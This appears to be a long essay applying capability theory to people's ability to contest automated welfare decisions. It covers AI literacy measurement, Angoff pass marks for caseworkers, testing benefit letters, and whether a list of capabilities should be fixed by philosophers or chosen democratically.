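Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, uses a third method for its official figures on digital skills. It asks people what they have done online in the last three months, and counts those who report at least one activity in each of five areas as having at least basic skills. This measures what people actually do, which the capability approach calls functionings. It would be a poor measure of the ability to contest decisions, because someone who has never appealed may never have received a wrong decision.

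No study seems to have shown that any AI literacy score, whether from a self-rating or a test, predicts who will contest a wrong decision. The evidence on catching errors is indirect. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) developed a test of knowledge about generative AI and found that it predicted students' performance on tasks with a chatbot's help better than their self-ratings did. This favors tests, but using a helpful chatbot well is different from noticing when it is wrong. Reading about ChatGPT's limitations did not clearly help the Estonian students notice its errors.

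Researchers could give people an AI literacy test, then send them ten mock decisions about their own finances, three of them wrong, and record which ones they object to. If high scorers objected to more of the wrong decisions and no more of the correct ones, the test would measure something useful to claimants.

The largest planned test is part of PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. In 2029 it will assess media and AI literacy for the first time, and the school framework will contribute to it. In reading and mathematics, PISA already treats one level of its scale as the minimum students need. If it did the same for AI literacy, countries could compare how many students fall short. But PISA tests samples of students and gives each student only some of the questions, so it can't certify that a particular person is competent. It also won't test adults, who receive most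 benefit letters and review most flags.

### Setting a pass mark

Even with a good test, someone has to set the pass mark. Boards that license doctors and other professionals often use the Angoff method, which the testing expert William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of judges imagines a *barely competent* candidate, one who only just deserves to pass. For each question, every judge estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The board averages the judges' estimates for each question and adds up the averages to get the pass mark.

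Suppose the benefit agency writes a test for caseworkers with four questions. Each question shows a file and asks what to do next. For the first, three judges estimate chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.8. Their averages for the other three questions are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. The pass mark is therefore

0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.6 out of 4.

This is the average score barely competent candidates would get if the judges are right about them. Nobody can score 2.6, so the agency has to require either two or three correct answers. The table compares these options for a barely competent candidate and for an unqualified one who has a 40 percent chance of answering each question correctly, assuming the answers are independent.

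| Correct answers required | Chance that a barely competent candidate fails | Chance that an unqualified candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 18% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% |

Which pass mark is better depends on the harm each kind of mistake does, not just on arithmetic. If the agency wrongly fails a competent caseworker, he retakes the test or loses the job. If it wrongly passes an unqualified one, hundreds of claimants may depend on him. This is a good reason to require three correct answers. But if the agency is short of staff, failing competent people also harms claimants, because the remaining caseworkers have less time for each file.

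A longer test makes the choice easier. With 40 questions of the same difficulty, the pass mark would be 26. Barely competent candidates would still fail about 43 percent of the time, because the method sets the mark at their average score. If the agency lowered the mark to 23, about 12 percent of them would fail, and about 2 percent of the unqualified candidates would pass.

The choice of judges matters as much as the length of the test. If people who advise claimants replaced the agency's managers on the panel, they might expect more of a barely competent caseworker and raise each estimate by 0.1. The pass mark would then rise from 2.6 to 3 on the short test and from 26 to 30 on the long one. Boards often let judges discuss their estimates and see how real candidates performed, which tends to bring their estimates closer. But a panel of managers may agree on a standard that claimants would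 reject, and the method provides no way to tell which panel is right.

For overseers, the agency can at least make bare competence less arbitrary by defining a barely competent caseworker as one whose overrides do only slightly more good than harm, given how often the software is wrong. Someone still has to judge how much worse a wrongful stop is than a wrongful restart, but the judges then have a specific kind of caseworker to imagine.

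Adding up points also lets a candidate offset failure in one area with success in another. A caseworker could pass the four-question test while getting the back-wages question wrong, and then confirm every back-wage error that reaches him. The agency could prevent this by requiring correct answers to certain questions or setting a separate pass mark for each kind of error.

### Testing the letter

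A pass mark suits caseworkers, who need a qualification, but not claimants, who are entitled to contest a decision without one. Judges setting a pass mark for claimants would also find it hard to imagine a barely competent one, because how much a claimant needs to know depends on how clearly the agency writes its letter.

It would make more sense to test the letter. The agency could show it to 100 people similar to its claimants, including people with little schooling, and ask them which figure is in dispute, what would prove it wrong, and where and by when to send a reply. If a panel has decided that at least 90 must answer all three questions correctly and only 60 do, the agency has failed the test and must rewrite the letter.

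Choosing 90 over 80 or 95 would still be a value judgment, and the panel would have to word the requirement carefully. If it required only that 90 people answer each question correctly, a different ten could fail each question, leaving as few as 70 with everything they need to object. Whatever number the panel chose, the agency would still owe help to the people who couldn't use the letter.

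## The case for a fixed list of capabilities

Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, argues that every government must secure ten capabilities for its citizens, each up to a threshold. DigComp, by contrast, describes 523 things people could usefully learn about digital technology but gives them no claim against a government that never teaches them. If a real chance to contest automated decisions is on Nussbaum's list, or follows from something on it, a benefit agency owes claimants that chance even when most voters would rather spend the money on something else.

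### Ten capabilities and a threshold for each

Nussbaum asks which freedoms are so central that a life without them isn't worthy of human dignity. She admits that dignity is a vague idea, so anyone who proposes an entitlement has to show how it connects with others that people already accept. For centuries, few people understood that a wife's right to refuse sex with her husband was crucial. The argument for it is that safety at home affects a woman's health and her equality as a citizen and worker. The ability to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head has no such connections, so governments needn't protect it. Nussbaum judges an entitlement by the quality of the argument for it, not by how many people support it, because unfair conditions can distort what people want.

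Her ten central capabilities are:

1. life, meaning a life of normal length;
2. bodily health, including food and shelter;
3. bodily integrity, including free movement and safety from violence;
4. senses, imagination and thought, developed by an adequate education;
5. emotions, such as love, grief and justified anger;
6. practical reason, or forming an idea of a good life and planning one's own;
7. affiliation, or living with others and having their respect as an equal;
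8. other species, or living with concern for animals and nature;
9. play;
10. control over one's environment, both political (taking part in political choices) and material (holding property and seeking work on equal terms).

A just government must bring each person above the threshold in all ten areas, and it can't make up for a shortfall in one with more of another or with money. Someone whose government violates her religious freedom has a claim against it even if she is comfortable and well fed. Likewise, a generous benefit wouldn't excuse the agency's refusal to hear the claimant.

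Sometimes a government seems unable to provide two capabilities at once. Poor parents in India may keep their children out of school because the family needs the children's wages. Nussbaum thinks any choice in such a case wrongs someone, even if one option is clearly better, and that governments should look for a way to remove the conflict. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the lost wages. A benefit agency with too few staff might face a similar conflict between paying claims quickly and hearing objections carefully. It could ease the conflict by continuing to pay each claimant until it has heard her objection.

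Governments owe people these capabilities as opportunities, so the claimant may decide that objecting isn't worth her time. The threshold is the same for everyone, and people who need more help to reach it should get more. Nussbaum allows a surrogate to exercise some capabilities for a person with a cognitive disability. This supports giving the claimant an adviser if she can't write the objection herself.

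### Which items help someone who wants to object

*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) applies two items on Nussbaum's list to automated decisions about jobs, loans and healthcare. Opaque decisions may inhibit practical reason, because a person who doesn't know why a bank refused her has trouble preparing for the next application. Decisions that people can't contest may inhibit control over their environment. Lundgard treats the list as a guide, since Nussbaum didn't write it for software and it doesn't directly apply.

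The argument from practical reason is sound, but it supports explanations that help people plan, and these may not help them contest a decision. The loan applicant who had paid off his car loan, for example, could plan to earn 200 euros more and never learn that the bank had the wrong figure for his debts.

Control over one's environment covers some decisions better than others. A rejected job applicant can appeal directly to the right to seek work on equal terms. The housing benefit claimant's case fits less well, because her benefit is neither a job nor property in the ordinary sense, and the decision to stop it is administrative, not political. Her loss fits more easily under bodily health, which includes shelter, but a government could provide shelter without giving her a hearing.

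Two other items fill part of this gap. An adequate education, as Nussbaum describes it, includes at least literacy and basic mathematics, which is enough to compare two income figures if the agency prints them in its letter. Affiliation includes being treated as a person of equal worth, and here she makes an exception to her rule that governments provide only opportunities. She imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny, sells respectful treatment for a penny, and humiliates anyone who keeps the money. She rejects this because respect must not be optional. An agency that presumes people guilty until they prove otherwise, as happened under Robodebt, arguably fails this requirement even if everyone can appeal.

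None of the ten items mentions appeals. Nussbaum comes closest when she discusses *capability security*, the idea, taken from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, that people should be able to count on having their capabilities in the future. A constitution can help, but only if people have adequate access to the courts and good reason to trust the judges. A tenant who has shelter this month does not have it securely if the rent depends on a payment that software can stop without a hearing.

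### Using the list to examine software

Lundgard also shows how developers can distribute a resource fairly and still leave people without a capability. Online job platforms use algorithms to pick promising candidates and send them timed tests. Suppose the developers ensure that disabled candidates receive a fair number of these tests. A blind candidate may still be unable to complete hers if it doesn't work with a screen reader, which converts a page into speech or braille. To find out whether she has a real opportunity, the developers would also have to ask whether she can reach a human recruiter, request an accessible version and contest the result.

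Lundgard outlines a method in which developers can score each capability from 0 to 1, average the scores, and improve the system until everyone reaches a baseline. The averaging conflicts with Nussbaum's ban on trading one capability against another. Suppose the benefit agency scores 1 for clear explanations, 1 for generous deadlines and 0 for having a reviewer who can change a decision. Its average is 0.67, so it would pass a baseline of 0.6 even though no objection could change a decision.

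Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, propose an audit based on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities. They consider an AI tool ethically controversial if it negatively affects any of these capabilities. To find such effects, auditors examine conversion factors, the conditions that determine whether people can benefit from a resource. They ask which conversion factors users need to benefit from the tool and how its design accounts for them.

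One example is a widely used American algorithm that estimated patients' health risks from how much had been spent on their care. It wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Spending is a reasonable sign of illness only among people who can get care, which may require insurance, a stable income and a clinic nearby. The developers had assumed that everyone had these things.

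An auditor could examine the claimant's letter in the same way. The agency may assume that she has a fixed address, reads the official language, can phone during office hours, and has an employer who answers requests. Each assumption is easy to check, and the agency could often remove one by changing the procedure. This seems the most practical use of the list so far. But Ratti and Graves intend their audit as an internal exercise that goes beyond legal compliance, so an organization could ignore the results. Nussbaum, by contrast, wants her list to bind governments.

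### Equal citizens and free agents

Elizabeth Anderson derives her list from equality rather than dignity. As Lundgard reports, it consists of the capabilities that let people function as equal citizens in a democratic society. Citizenship here includes dealings with employers, shops and offices as well as politics. Equals owe each other a hearing and a reply, and nobody should have to grovel to get what they are owed. A tenant near Boston who has to describe her treatment for depression to keep her home might therefore have a complaint even if she wins.

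Anderson doesn't think society must teach everyone to play cards, because being bad at cards doesn't make anyone a second-class citizen, and society can make sure it never does. The same reasoning applies to machine learning. A claimant who doesn't understand it is at a disadvantage only if the agency designs an appeals procedure that requires her to understand it.

Rutger Claassen bases his theory of capabilities on agency. In *The Foundations of Capability Theory*, Claassen and Düwell (2013) argue that Nussbaum's theory has flaws in how it selects and justifies capabilities. *An Agency-based Capability Theory of Justice* (Claassen, 2017) replaces the idea of a dignified life with the ability to navigate freely between social practices, such as jobs, religions and marriages. People with this *navigational agency* can decide which practices to join or leave and settle conflicts between them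 on their own terms. *Capabilities in a Just Society* (Claassen, 2018) groups the capabilities people need for this into three sets: empowerment, subsistence and political capabilities.

A review of *Capabilities in a Just Society* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes three sets of capabilities. The first includes education and civil liberties, the second includes health, housing and food, and the third includes political participation and legal standing. The review suggests that Claassen is developing Anderson's claim that people are entitled to whatever they need to avoid or escape oppressive relationships. The table shows which part of each theory comes closest to what the claimant needs.

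| Need | Nussbaum | Anderson | Claassen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the decision | Practical reason | A reply, as an equal | Nothing explicit |
| Ability to write an objection | Thought developed by education | Enough literacy to take part as an equal | Education |
| A hearing | Access to courts, as security for other capabilities | Other people's duty to listen | Legal standing |
| A home while she waits | Bodily health, including shelter | Shelter | Housing |

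Legal standing is the most explicit protection in the table, but Claassen's emphasis on moving between practices suits some people better than others. A driver whose account Uber deactivates may be able to work for another company. The claimant has no other benefit agency to go to, so being able to leave helps her little. She depends on another part of the theory, which the review describes as a fair chance to change a practice from within.

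Claassen also has a more developed account of thresholds, on which each person should have the capabilities needed to develop navigational agency, and the worst off have some priority below that level. Suppose 85 of 100 test readers understand the agency's letter and the target is 90. The agency could reach the target by helping five people who nearly understood the letter, while doing nothing for ten who can't read. Claassen's priority rule counts against this. The theory also favors equality for *positional goods*, whose value depends on how much of them other people have. Legal help may be one, since a claimant's volunteer adviser is less useful if the agency sends a barrister.

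The focus on agency leaves out some injustices. Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* argues that members of a historically marginalized group could all have navigational agency while gaps in wealth and health remained, and that Claassen's theory could not easily explain what was wrong. A bank that refuses loans to women more often than to men with the same finances might escape criticism under that theory if the women could borrow elsewhere. Nussbaum's list covers this case more easily, because affiliation requires protection against sex discrimination.

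### What a short list leaves open

The agency's managers could not tell from the three lists whether to give claimants ten or thirty days to object. Nussbaum expects this, since she keeps the items abstract and leaves each country to specify them, mainly through its constitutional law, with courts interpreting the constitution and legislators writing statutes. For example, a constitution might guarantee the claimant a fair hearing, a statute might require reasons and a reviewer who can change the decision, and a regulation might set the deadline at thirty days.

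This division of labor answers much of the objection. The agency can't define its own duty, as it largely can when a law requires only "necessary" competence. The list can also settle extreme cases by itself, such as that of the Houston teachers who lost their jobs over scores they had no way to check, but it offers little help in choosing between twenty days and thirty. Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, argues that no single list can serve every purpose, so a list written for constitutions may be unsuited to that choice.

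The lack of a clear threshold is a more serious gap. Ratti and Graves say that Nussbaum's threshold is unclear, and they don't supply one. Nussbaum leaves the level to each country and advises it to aim high without being utopian. No country can meet a threshold that is too high, but people can reach one that is too low and still lack what dignity requires. Her advice is sensible, but a government could call almost any level ambitious.

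Nussbaum distinguishes capabilities that must be equal from those for which an ample minimum may be enough. People need decent housing, for example, but probably not identical housing. Political entitlements must be equal, because giving women half as many votes as men would insult them however many votes they had. If the right to a hearing is a political entitlement like the vote, an adequate hearing isn't enough when other people get a better one. An agency that met homeowners in person and sent tenants to an online form would violate that standard even if the form worked well. A court could apply the standard because it doesn't require a numerical threshold.

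Critics also doubt that a philosopher has the authority to write such a list. Amartya Sen would leave the choice to public reasoning among the people affected, while Claassen's *Making Capability Lists* defends the philosophical approach. Nussbaum calls her list a proposal and invites people to argue that an item isn't central enough to deserve special protection. Ratti and Graves, however, read her as allowing additions but no removals. Liberal Currents compares the list to a provisional bill of rights that Nussbaum expects people from other cultures and disciplines to amend.

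Nussbaum has some reason to distrust existing preferences here. Someone surveying people like the Salvadoran applicant near Boston, who felt too grateful to appeal, might conclude that they care little about appeals, when they have learned to expect nothing from the authorities. The case for a fixed list is also stronger because Nussbaum, Anderson and Claassen reach similar conclusions about the claimant from different starting points, though Claassen built on the other two theories.

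But a good argument can't bind a government until someone with the authority turns it into law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nussbaum wants countries to put her list into their constitutions, which they would have to do through their own political procedures. For policy work, Robeyns mentions the option of starting from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead. The United Nations has already adopted it, and its right to an effective remedy from national courts is closer to what the claimant needs than any of Nussbaum's ten items.

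Nussbaum's list is less likely to go out of date than competence frameworks, which name particular tools and tasks, because its items mention no technology. If the agency replaces its matching software with an AI agent, the claimant will still need to plan her life and have a secure home. Only the local rules will need rewriting, for example to require a record of which steps the agent took. Ratti and Graves point out that technology can still change what people understand by a capability, as social media has done with affiliation. Similarly, if AI assistants come to write most objections, people may disagree about whether someone who never reads her own objection has really taken part.

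### Is contesting a capability of its own?

Liberal Currents warns that once theorists start naming capabilities, it isn't obvious where they should stop, which is a reason to hesitate before adding an eleventh item, "being able to contest decisions that affect one". Robeyns makes the related complaint that writers call things capabilities merely because they are important. Breena Holland, for example, calls the working of the natural environment a "meta-capability" because every other capability depends on it. Robeyns agrees that people can't live without it, but would call it a precondition, because a capability is a real opportunity to do or be something and an ecosystem isn't. Robeyns would also distinguish replaceable preconditions from irreplaceable ones.

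By this test, an appeals office, a clear letter and a log of the software's decisions are all preconditions. Contesting is something a person does, so the real opportunity to contest is a capability. But people also contest decisions to protect other things, such as a home or a job. If that were the only reason to value the opportunity, an agency could replace it with anything that protected those things equally well.

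Suppose one agency corrects 90 percent of its errors by hearing objections, and another corrects 90 percent through audits but hears nobody. The second seems to treat people worse, because they have no way to make anyone answer them. This would not be so if contesting decisions mattered only as a means of correcting errors. Nussbaum holds that options have value in themselves, and Anderson would add that people who can't demand a reply aren't being treated as equals.

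Contesting is probably valuable both in itself and as a means to other things, but it doesn't need its own place among Nussbaum's ten capabilities. A country can treat it as something that affiliation and control over one's environment require when officials or companies make decisions about people. This keeps the list short while still giving claimants something to enforce. Nussbaum would also let governments prioritize a *fertile* capability, one that promotes several others, and contesting is often fertile. A successful objection can restore a claimant's rent money, and with it her health and her ability to plan.

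The claimant also needs the caseworker to have the power to restart a payment. Nussbaum's list protects the caseworker himself mainly as a worker. Her tenth item includes being able to exercise practical reason at work, and a caseworker who confirms 300 flags a day and can only attach comments to them has little chance to do so.

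## The case for a democratically chosen list

Nussbaum wrote a list of capabilities and invited criticism of it, whereas Amartya Sen thinks the people a list affects should help choose it. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he explained why he would not supply a fixed list. People assess capabilities for many purposes, such as measuring poverty or specifying human rights, and he argued that each purpose requires public discussion to select the relevant capabilities and decide how much each one counts.

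### Sen's objection to a final list

Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, gives examples of why one list can't serve everywhere and forever. When Mahbub ul Haq asked him in 1989 to help create a human development index, they chose a very short list that they could calculate from available statistics. That list was suitable for comparing countries but would make a poor constitution. Conditions also change. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary education and basic health rather than on whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet has since made communication important to all Indians. Discussion can also change what people consider important. Feminist economists, for example, drew attention to freedom from fixed family roles, which others had barely recognized.

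Sen objects to a list that theorists complete without public discussion and that nobody may change afterwards, but not to lists as such. He has used them since 1979, calls Nussbaum's extremely useful for securing minimal rights against deprivation, and expects some basic capabilities to appear on every society's list.

Sen also doubts that any list of capabilities could cover everything the housing benefit claimant is owed. In one of his examples, Natasha decides to go out for the evening, and the authorities then order her to go out. She does what she would have chosen anyway, but the order still violates what he calls the *process* aspect of her freedom. Capabilities describe a different aspect, which he calls *opportunity*. Similarly, a court that sentences someone without a proper trial violates a right even if a fair trial would have had the same result. The claimant would therefore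 have a complaint if the agency refused to hear her, even if it had been right to stop her payment. A list for welfare decisions should include features of the procedure as well as things claimants can do.

In *Critiques and Debates*, a chapter of *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, Robeyns settles part of the dispute with Nussbaum by separating the general capability approach from particular theories and applications. The general approach needs no list, but anyone who applies it, for instance to judge a benefit agency, has to select some capabilities. The remaining disagreement is about how to select them. For policies, Sen would leave the selection to the people affected, so Robeyns concludes that his approach needs to draw on theories of democratic deliberation.

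In practice, philosophers on both sides may work in much the same way. Teaching notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* point out that Robeyns and Nussbaum both propose lists to mostly academic audiences and amend the lists after receiving comments. Those audiences probably include few benefit claimants.

### Claassen's defense and Byskov's reply

Claassen's *Making Capability Lists* defends the philosophers in four steps. He first separates epistemological objections from political ones. The epistemological objection is that a philosopher may not know enough about claimants' lives to write a good list for them, though she can learn more through research. The political objection is that she may have no authority to impose a list, which research can't give her.

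His second argument is that supporters of a democratically chosen list can't avoid philosophy, because they need at least a theory of democracy. Somebody has to decide who takes part in choosing the list, what information they receive, and what makes them equals in the discussion. Capability theorists would naturally judge this equality by what participants can do, such as obtain information and speak without fear. They would then need a list of capabilities before the discussion that is supposed to produce one.

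Third, Claassen denies that a philosopher's list bypasses voters, because the philosopher offers it as a citizen and voters can reject it. He even considers this approach more respectful of democracy than Sen's position. His argument is convincing while the list is only a proposal. But if a country puts Nussbaum's list into its constitution, as she wants, later voters may find it very hard to remove an item.

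Claassen observes that philosophers can improve their lists by drawing on public debates and other evidence, but that this may expose them to more political criticism, because a philosopher who says she has consulted the public may appear to speak on its behalf.

In *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities*, Byskov (2017) replies that the division into two camps makes the approach harder to use. He thinks the philosophical camp overestimates how much theory the selection requires, while the democratic camp could learn from problems philosophers raise. Claassen wants philosophers to pay more attention to democratic debate, but Byskov would rather look for ways philosophy can strengthen democratic procedures. For example, a philosopher advising a public meeting on benefit appeals could leave the list to the meeting but point out that it was treating a right to appeal as if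 everyone could use it.

Byskov seems right about how much theory is necessary. Claassen's second argument shows that people need some capabilities before they can have a fair discussion, but they may need far fewer than ten. For example, a meeting about appeals can be fair even if nobody has first secured everyone's capability for play.

### The circularity problem

If taking part in choosing the list has even a few prerequisites, the people who most need the list will be the least able to contribute. Suppose the government asks the public what people should be able to do when an agency stops their benefit. To contribute, a claimant has to hear about the consultation, understand the questions, know what happened in her own case, and find the time to reply. She may lack some of these things precisely because the list that should secure them doesn't exist yet.

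The political theorist Kevin Olson calls this kind of problem the *paradox of enablement*. His *Reflexive Democracy* argues that the welfare state promotes political equality but also depends on it for legitimacy. *On the Circularity of Democratic Justice* argues that democratic deliberation produces just outcomes only if it is itself just, so unfair procedures and inadequate standards of justice may reinforce each other in a vicious circle. The article's solution is to give justice more weight than democracy.

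Sen's position is circular in a second way. Jansson (2016) argues in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* that Sen assumes deliberation is valuable although no deliberation has established this. Sen's procedure is therefore not neutral between ways of life. Byskov mentions a religious person who believes that questioning her beliefs would condemn her to hell, and she might reasonably refuse to subject them to public scrutiny. This is a good objection to claims of complete neutrality, but it matters less for benefit appeals, which people can discuss without questioning their faith.

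One response to the first circle is to start with an imperfect list and keep revising it. Whether this works depends on the starting point, because revision can make a bad start worse. As a hypothetical example, suppose a panel revises the list every three years. If claimants hold at least a fifth of the seats, they persuade the panel to improve the help claimants get, more of them can take part, and their share of the seats rises by 5 percentage points. If they hold less than a fifth, the panel cuts the help and their share falls by 5 points. After three revisions, a panel that started with 25 percent claimants has 40 percent, while one that started with 15 percent has none.

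A small fixed core could prevent this decline. A requirement belongs in the core if the people harmed by leaving it out couldn't complain to the next panel. If the panel sets a 14-day deadline and many people miss it, they can tell the next panel three years later. But if the panel doesn't require agencies to notify people of decisions, some will never learn that they have something to complain about. Others may not complain if they fear losing their benefits for speaking up. The core should therefore include notice, protection from retaliation, and a way for claimants to be heard when the panel revises the list.

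Someone has to choose this core before the public can, so accepting a core means accepting part of Claassen's second argument. The core could also grow, because people debate better when they are educated, healthy and securely housed, and adding all of this would bring back much of Nussbaum's list. Anderson's idea of equal citizenship would also expand the core. One way to keep it small is to include only what a person needs to be heard when someone helps them. The Salvadoran applicant near Boston, for example, won her appeal through a case manager without understanding the original decision.

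Another response is to inform people as part of the procedure. In a citizens' jury, a small group, usually chosen by lot, hears witnesses and discusses a question before making recommendations. Burchardt (2014), in *Deliberative research as a tool to make value judgements*, explains that deliberative research tries to discover the public's informed, considered and collective view. Poverty researchers often need a better justification for a threshold than convention, and she asks when deliberation can provide one.

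A jury informs only its own members, and whoever chooses the witnesses can influence the result. A few days may also be too short for someone who has never spoken in public to become confident. Juries therefore reduce the circularity but do not remove it, and they work best alongside a fixed core and regular revision.

### When most voters are not claimants

Even well-informed voters may set a low minimum for a group they don't belong to. Suppose a better appeals service would cost each of 1,000 adults 2 euros a year and be worth 100 euros a year to each of the 50 who claim housing benefit. The service would cost 2,000 euros a year in total and be worth 5,000. But if everyone voted in their own interest, 950 people would vote against it.

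Many people care about more than their own interests. Vizard (2010), in *Developing and agreeing a capability list in the British context*, analyzed a 2005 survey with a core sample of about 10,000 people. Eighty-five percent said that people in the UK should have a right to be looked after by the state if they can't look after themselves, though only 62 percent thought people had it. Ninety-six percent supported the right to be treated fairly and equally. These results are encouraging, but supporting fair treatment in general is easier than paying for it when a claimant is suspected of fraud. The survey's list of rights didn't include the right to appeal against an official decision.

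A jury selected by lot may include no claimants. If 5 percent of adults claim housing benefit, a jury of 12 has a 54 percent chance of including none (0.95^12 ≈ 0.54), and a jury of 50 still has about an 8 percent chance. The organizers could reserve seats for claimants, who could explain what happens when the rent is late, but the other jurors could still outvote them.

Sen has a partial answer. He thinks a claim to a right depends on whether it would survive open and informed discussion, not on whether a majority votes for it. Following Adam Smith, he wants this discussion to include views from outside the society concerned, which can expose local prejudice. A majority that refuses to listen to claimants doesn't meet this standard. But claimants can use the standard only to argue their case, and they also need an institution that can stop the majority from acting on its prejudice.

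### How Britain combined law and deliberation

Britain tried a procedure that limits what a majority can remove from a list of capabilities. In the 2000s, the government's Equalities Review, which investigated persistent inequality, needed such a list to measure it. *Definition of equality and framework for measurement* (Burchardt and Vizard, 2007) recommended drawing a core list from international human rights law, then having the public supplement and refine it. The core list would reflect agreements among many countries rather than one expert's opinion, and public deliberation would make the full list more legitimate and better suited to life in Britain.

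Two rounds of workshops and interviews involved 202 people. The table, based on figures from Vizard, shows who they were.

| Participants | Format | Number |
|---|---|---|
| General public, London and Edinburgh | Full-day workshops | 60 |
| General public, Cardiff and Wrexham | 3 hours | 20 |
| Elderly people and carers | Half a day | 32 |
| Parents and children | Half a day | 27 |
| Lesbian, gay and bisexual people; people with mobility impairments; teenagers; people from ethnic minorities | Four groups, 1.5 to 2 hours each | 32 |
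| Pakistani women; Bangladeshi men | Two groups, 3 hours each | 16 |
| People with sensory impairments or dyslexia, people of different faiths, young adults, transgender people | Individual or paired interviews | 15 |

The organizers took care to include people at risk of discrimination, but gave most of these groups far less time than the full day they gave 60 members of the general public. No group was made up specifically of benefit claimants, although some participants probably received benefits. The sample was not meant to be statistically representative.

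In the first round, participants discussed what people need to flourish before seeing a plain-English version of the list based on human rights. This order was sensible because people who see a finished list first may simply approve it. Their suggestions overlapped with much of the human rights list, including health, education, safety and protection by the law. Across the two rounds, participants added creativity, access to information technology, caring for others, time with family and friends, self-esteem and hope for the future.

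Several groups thought that the ability to form and join a trade union was not essential. It stayed on the list because the researchers let the public add to the human rights core but not remove anything from it. They doubted that a small sample should overrule rights that most countries had recognized in treaties. This rule limits the public's choice considerably, but it gives an unpopular minority some protection that a vote can't provide.

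Vizard summarizes Robeyns's criteria for procedures like this one as including legitimacy, transparency and the possibility of revision. Two lists with the same items can differ in legitimacy if people chose them in different ways. The British procedure does well on transparency, since its designers published the list's sources and explained why the union item stayed on the list. They also recommended repeating the deliberation periodically, but without reopening the human rights core.

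Of the list's ten areas, the one on legal security comes closest to the claimant's needs. It includes a fair trial and access to "information and advocacy as necessary". The area on participation is less helpful because, for adults, it refers to taking part in decision-making in general. The version for children adds encouragement and support to take part in decisions that directly affect their lives, and being listened to with respect, both of which would also help the claimant.

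In the consultation, organizations representing ethnic minorities were the most critical of the capability approach, partly because they feared that a minimum threshold would stigmatize people who fell below it. Burchardt and Vizard responded that a missing capability indicates that society has failed to provide a real opportunity, and that monitoring equality means looking at the whole distribution as well as at the people below a minimum. An agency could reduce the risk of this stigma by reporting that 40 percent of test readers couldn't use its letter, rather than that 40 percent of claimants lack appeal skills.

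Byskov's later work gives philosophy and the public equal priority. Theorists write one list, the public writes another, and both sides then discuss the differences and try to agree on a third. If they can't agree, a vote could settle the conflicts. Suppose theorists want payments to continue during an appeal and hearings to be in person, while the public wants payments suspended and hearings in writing. Each side has 100 votes to divide between the two disputes. The theorists put 70 on payments and 30 on hearings, and the public puts 40 on payments and 60 on hearings. Payments would then continue, and hearings would be in writing.

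If theorists and the rest of the public get equal numbers of votes to divide between two disputes, each side wins the one it cares about more, which may be useful when a decision is urgent. But with only one dispute, both sides would put all their votes on it and tie. Giving a few theorists as many votes as everyone else is also hard to justify. For welfare appeals, the British rule seems safer because its fixed items come from treaties that governments have already accepted, and a claimant doesn't have to win a vote to keep them.

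### A draft list for welfare decisions

Suppose the benefit agency uses a similar procedure to decide what claimants should have when software helps to stop a payment. Lawyers start from the right to an effective remedy and draft a list of six items. A citizens' jury with seats reserved for claimants then discusses the list, and can ask whether a claimant could still contest a decision without each item. The table separates what the list's purpose seems to require from what the jury can choose.

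| Item | Required by the purpose | Open to choice |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The claimant learns of the decision and where to object | Letter, text or call; how long before the payment stops |
| Reasons in plain language | The facts and the rule that led to the decision | Languages; how many test readers must understand |
| Access to the file | The facts about her that the agency used | How much to reveal about fraud checks |
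| Help | Assistance for anyone who can't object alone | Who provides it and for how many hours |
| Time | Enough to obtain the proof the agency asks for | 14, 30 or 60 days; grounds for an extension |
| Reviewer with power | Someone who will consider her evidence and can change the decision | In person or in writing; one reviewer or a panel |

The list covers what each claimant is owed, including one who can't read the letter, so it must include help. This is the least obvious requirement, since many claimants can object without help. The jury may decide whether a charity or a public office provides it, but can't leave a claimant who needs help without any.

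Whether the notice must mention software is also debatable. The claimant could send proof of her back wages and get her money back without knowing that software had flagged her. But if nobody knew about the software, claimants could not compare their cases and tell the next jury about a pattern of errors. The agency should therefore have to disclose its use of software under the test for the fixed core.

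The jury has more freedom over the deadline. A longer deadline gives someone in hospital a chance to object and doesn't harm claimants who reply early, but the agency has to wait longer before it can treat a case as closed. No philosophical theory can show that 30 days is right and 28 is wrong. The jury can still rule out 14 days if the agency wants a document that employers usually take three weeks to provide.

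Choosing each level separately could leave objections undecided or reviewers without enough work. Suppose the agency's reviewers receive 50 objections a month and can decide 60, and the jury has money for two new posts. Each new adviser would help 40 more people a month to object, while each new reviewer could decide 60 more objections. If the jury funded two advisers, 130 people would object and the agency would decide only 60 cases. If it funded two reviewers, the agency would still decide only 50, because no more people would object. If it funded one of each, 90 people would object and all would get a decision.

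The jury should therefore compare complete packages. An agency with a long backlog needs reviewers more than advisers, while one with idle reviewers needs advisers more. Sen similarly argues that nobody can rank food above shelter in all circumstances, because their importance depends partly on how much of each people already have.

Claimants on the jury might also notice that the draft does nothing to help them pay the rent while they wait, and propose that payments continue until a reviewer has decided. Other jurors might want to remove access to the file because they fear it would help fraudsters. Under the British rule, the jury could add continued payments but could not remove access to the file, though it could limit what the file reveals about fraud checks.

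The jury could also help set the caseworker's standard by deciding how much worse a wrongful stop is than a wrongful restart. If 5 percent of stops are wrong and the jury considers a wrongful stop twice as bad, the caseworker must be more than 9.5 times as likely to override a wrong stop as a right one. If the jury considers it five times as bad, he must be more than 3.8 times as likely. He is 6 times as likely, so he would fail the first standard and pass the second.
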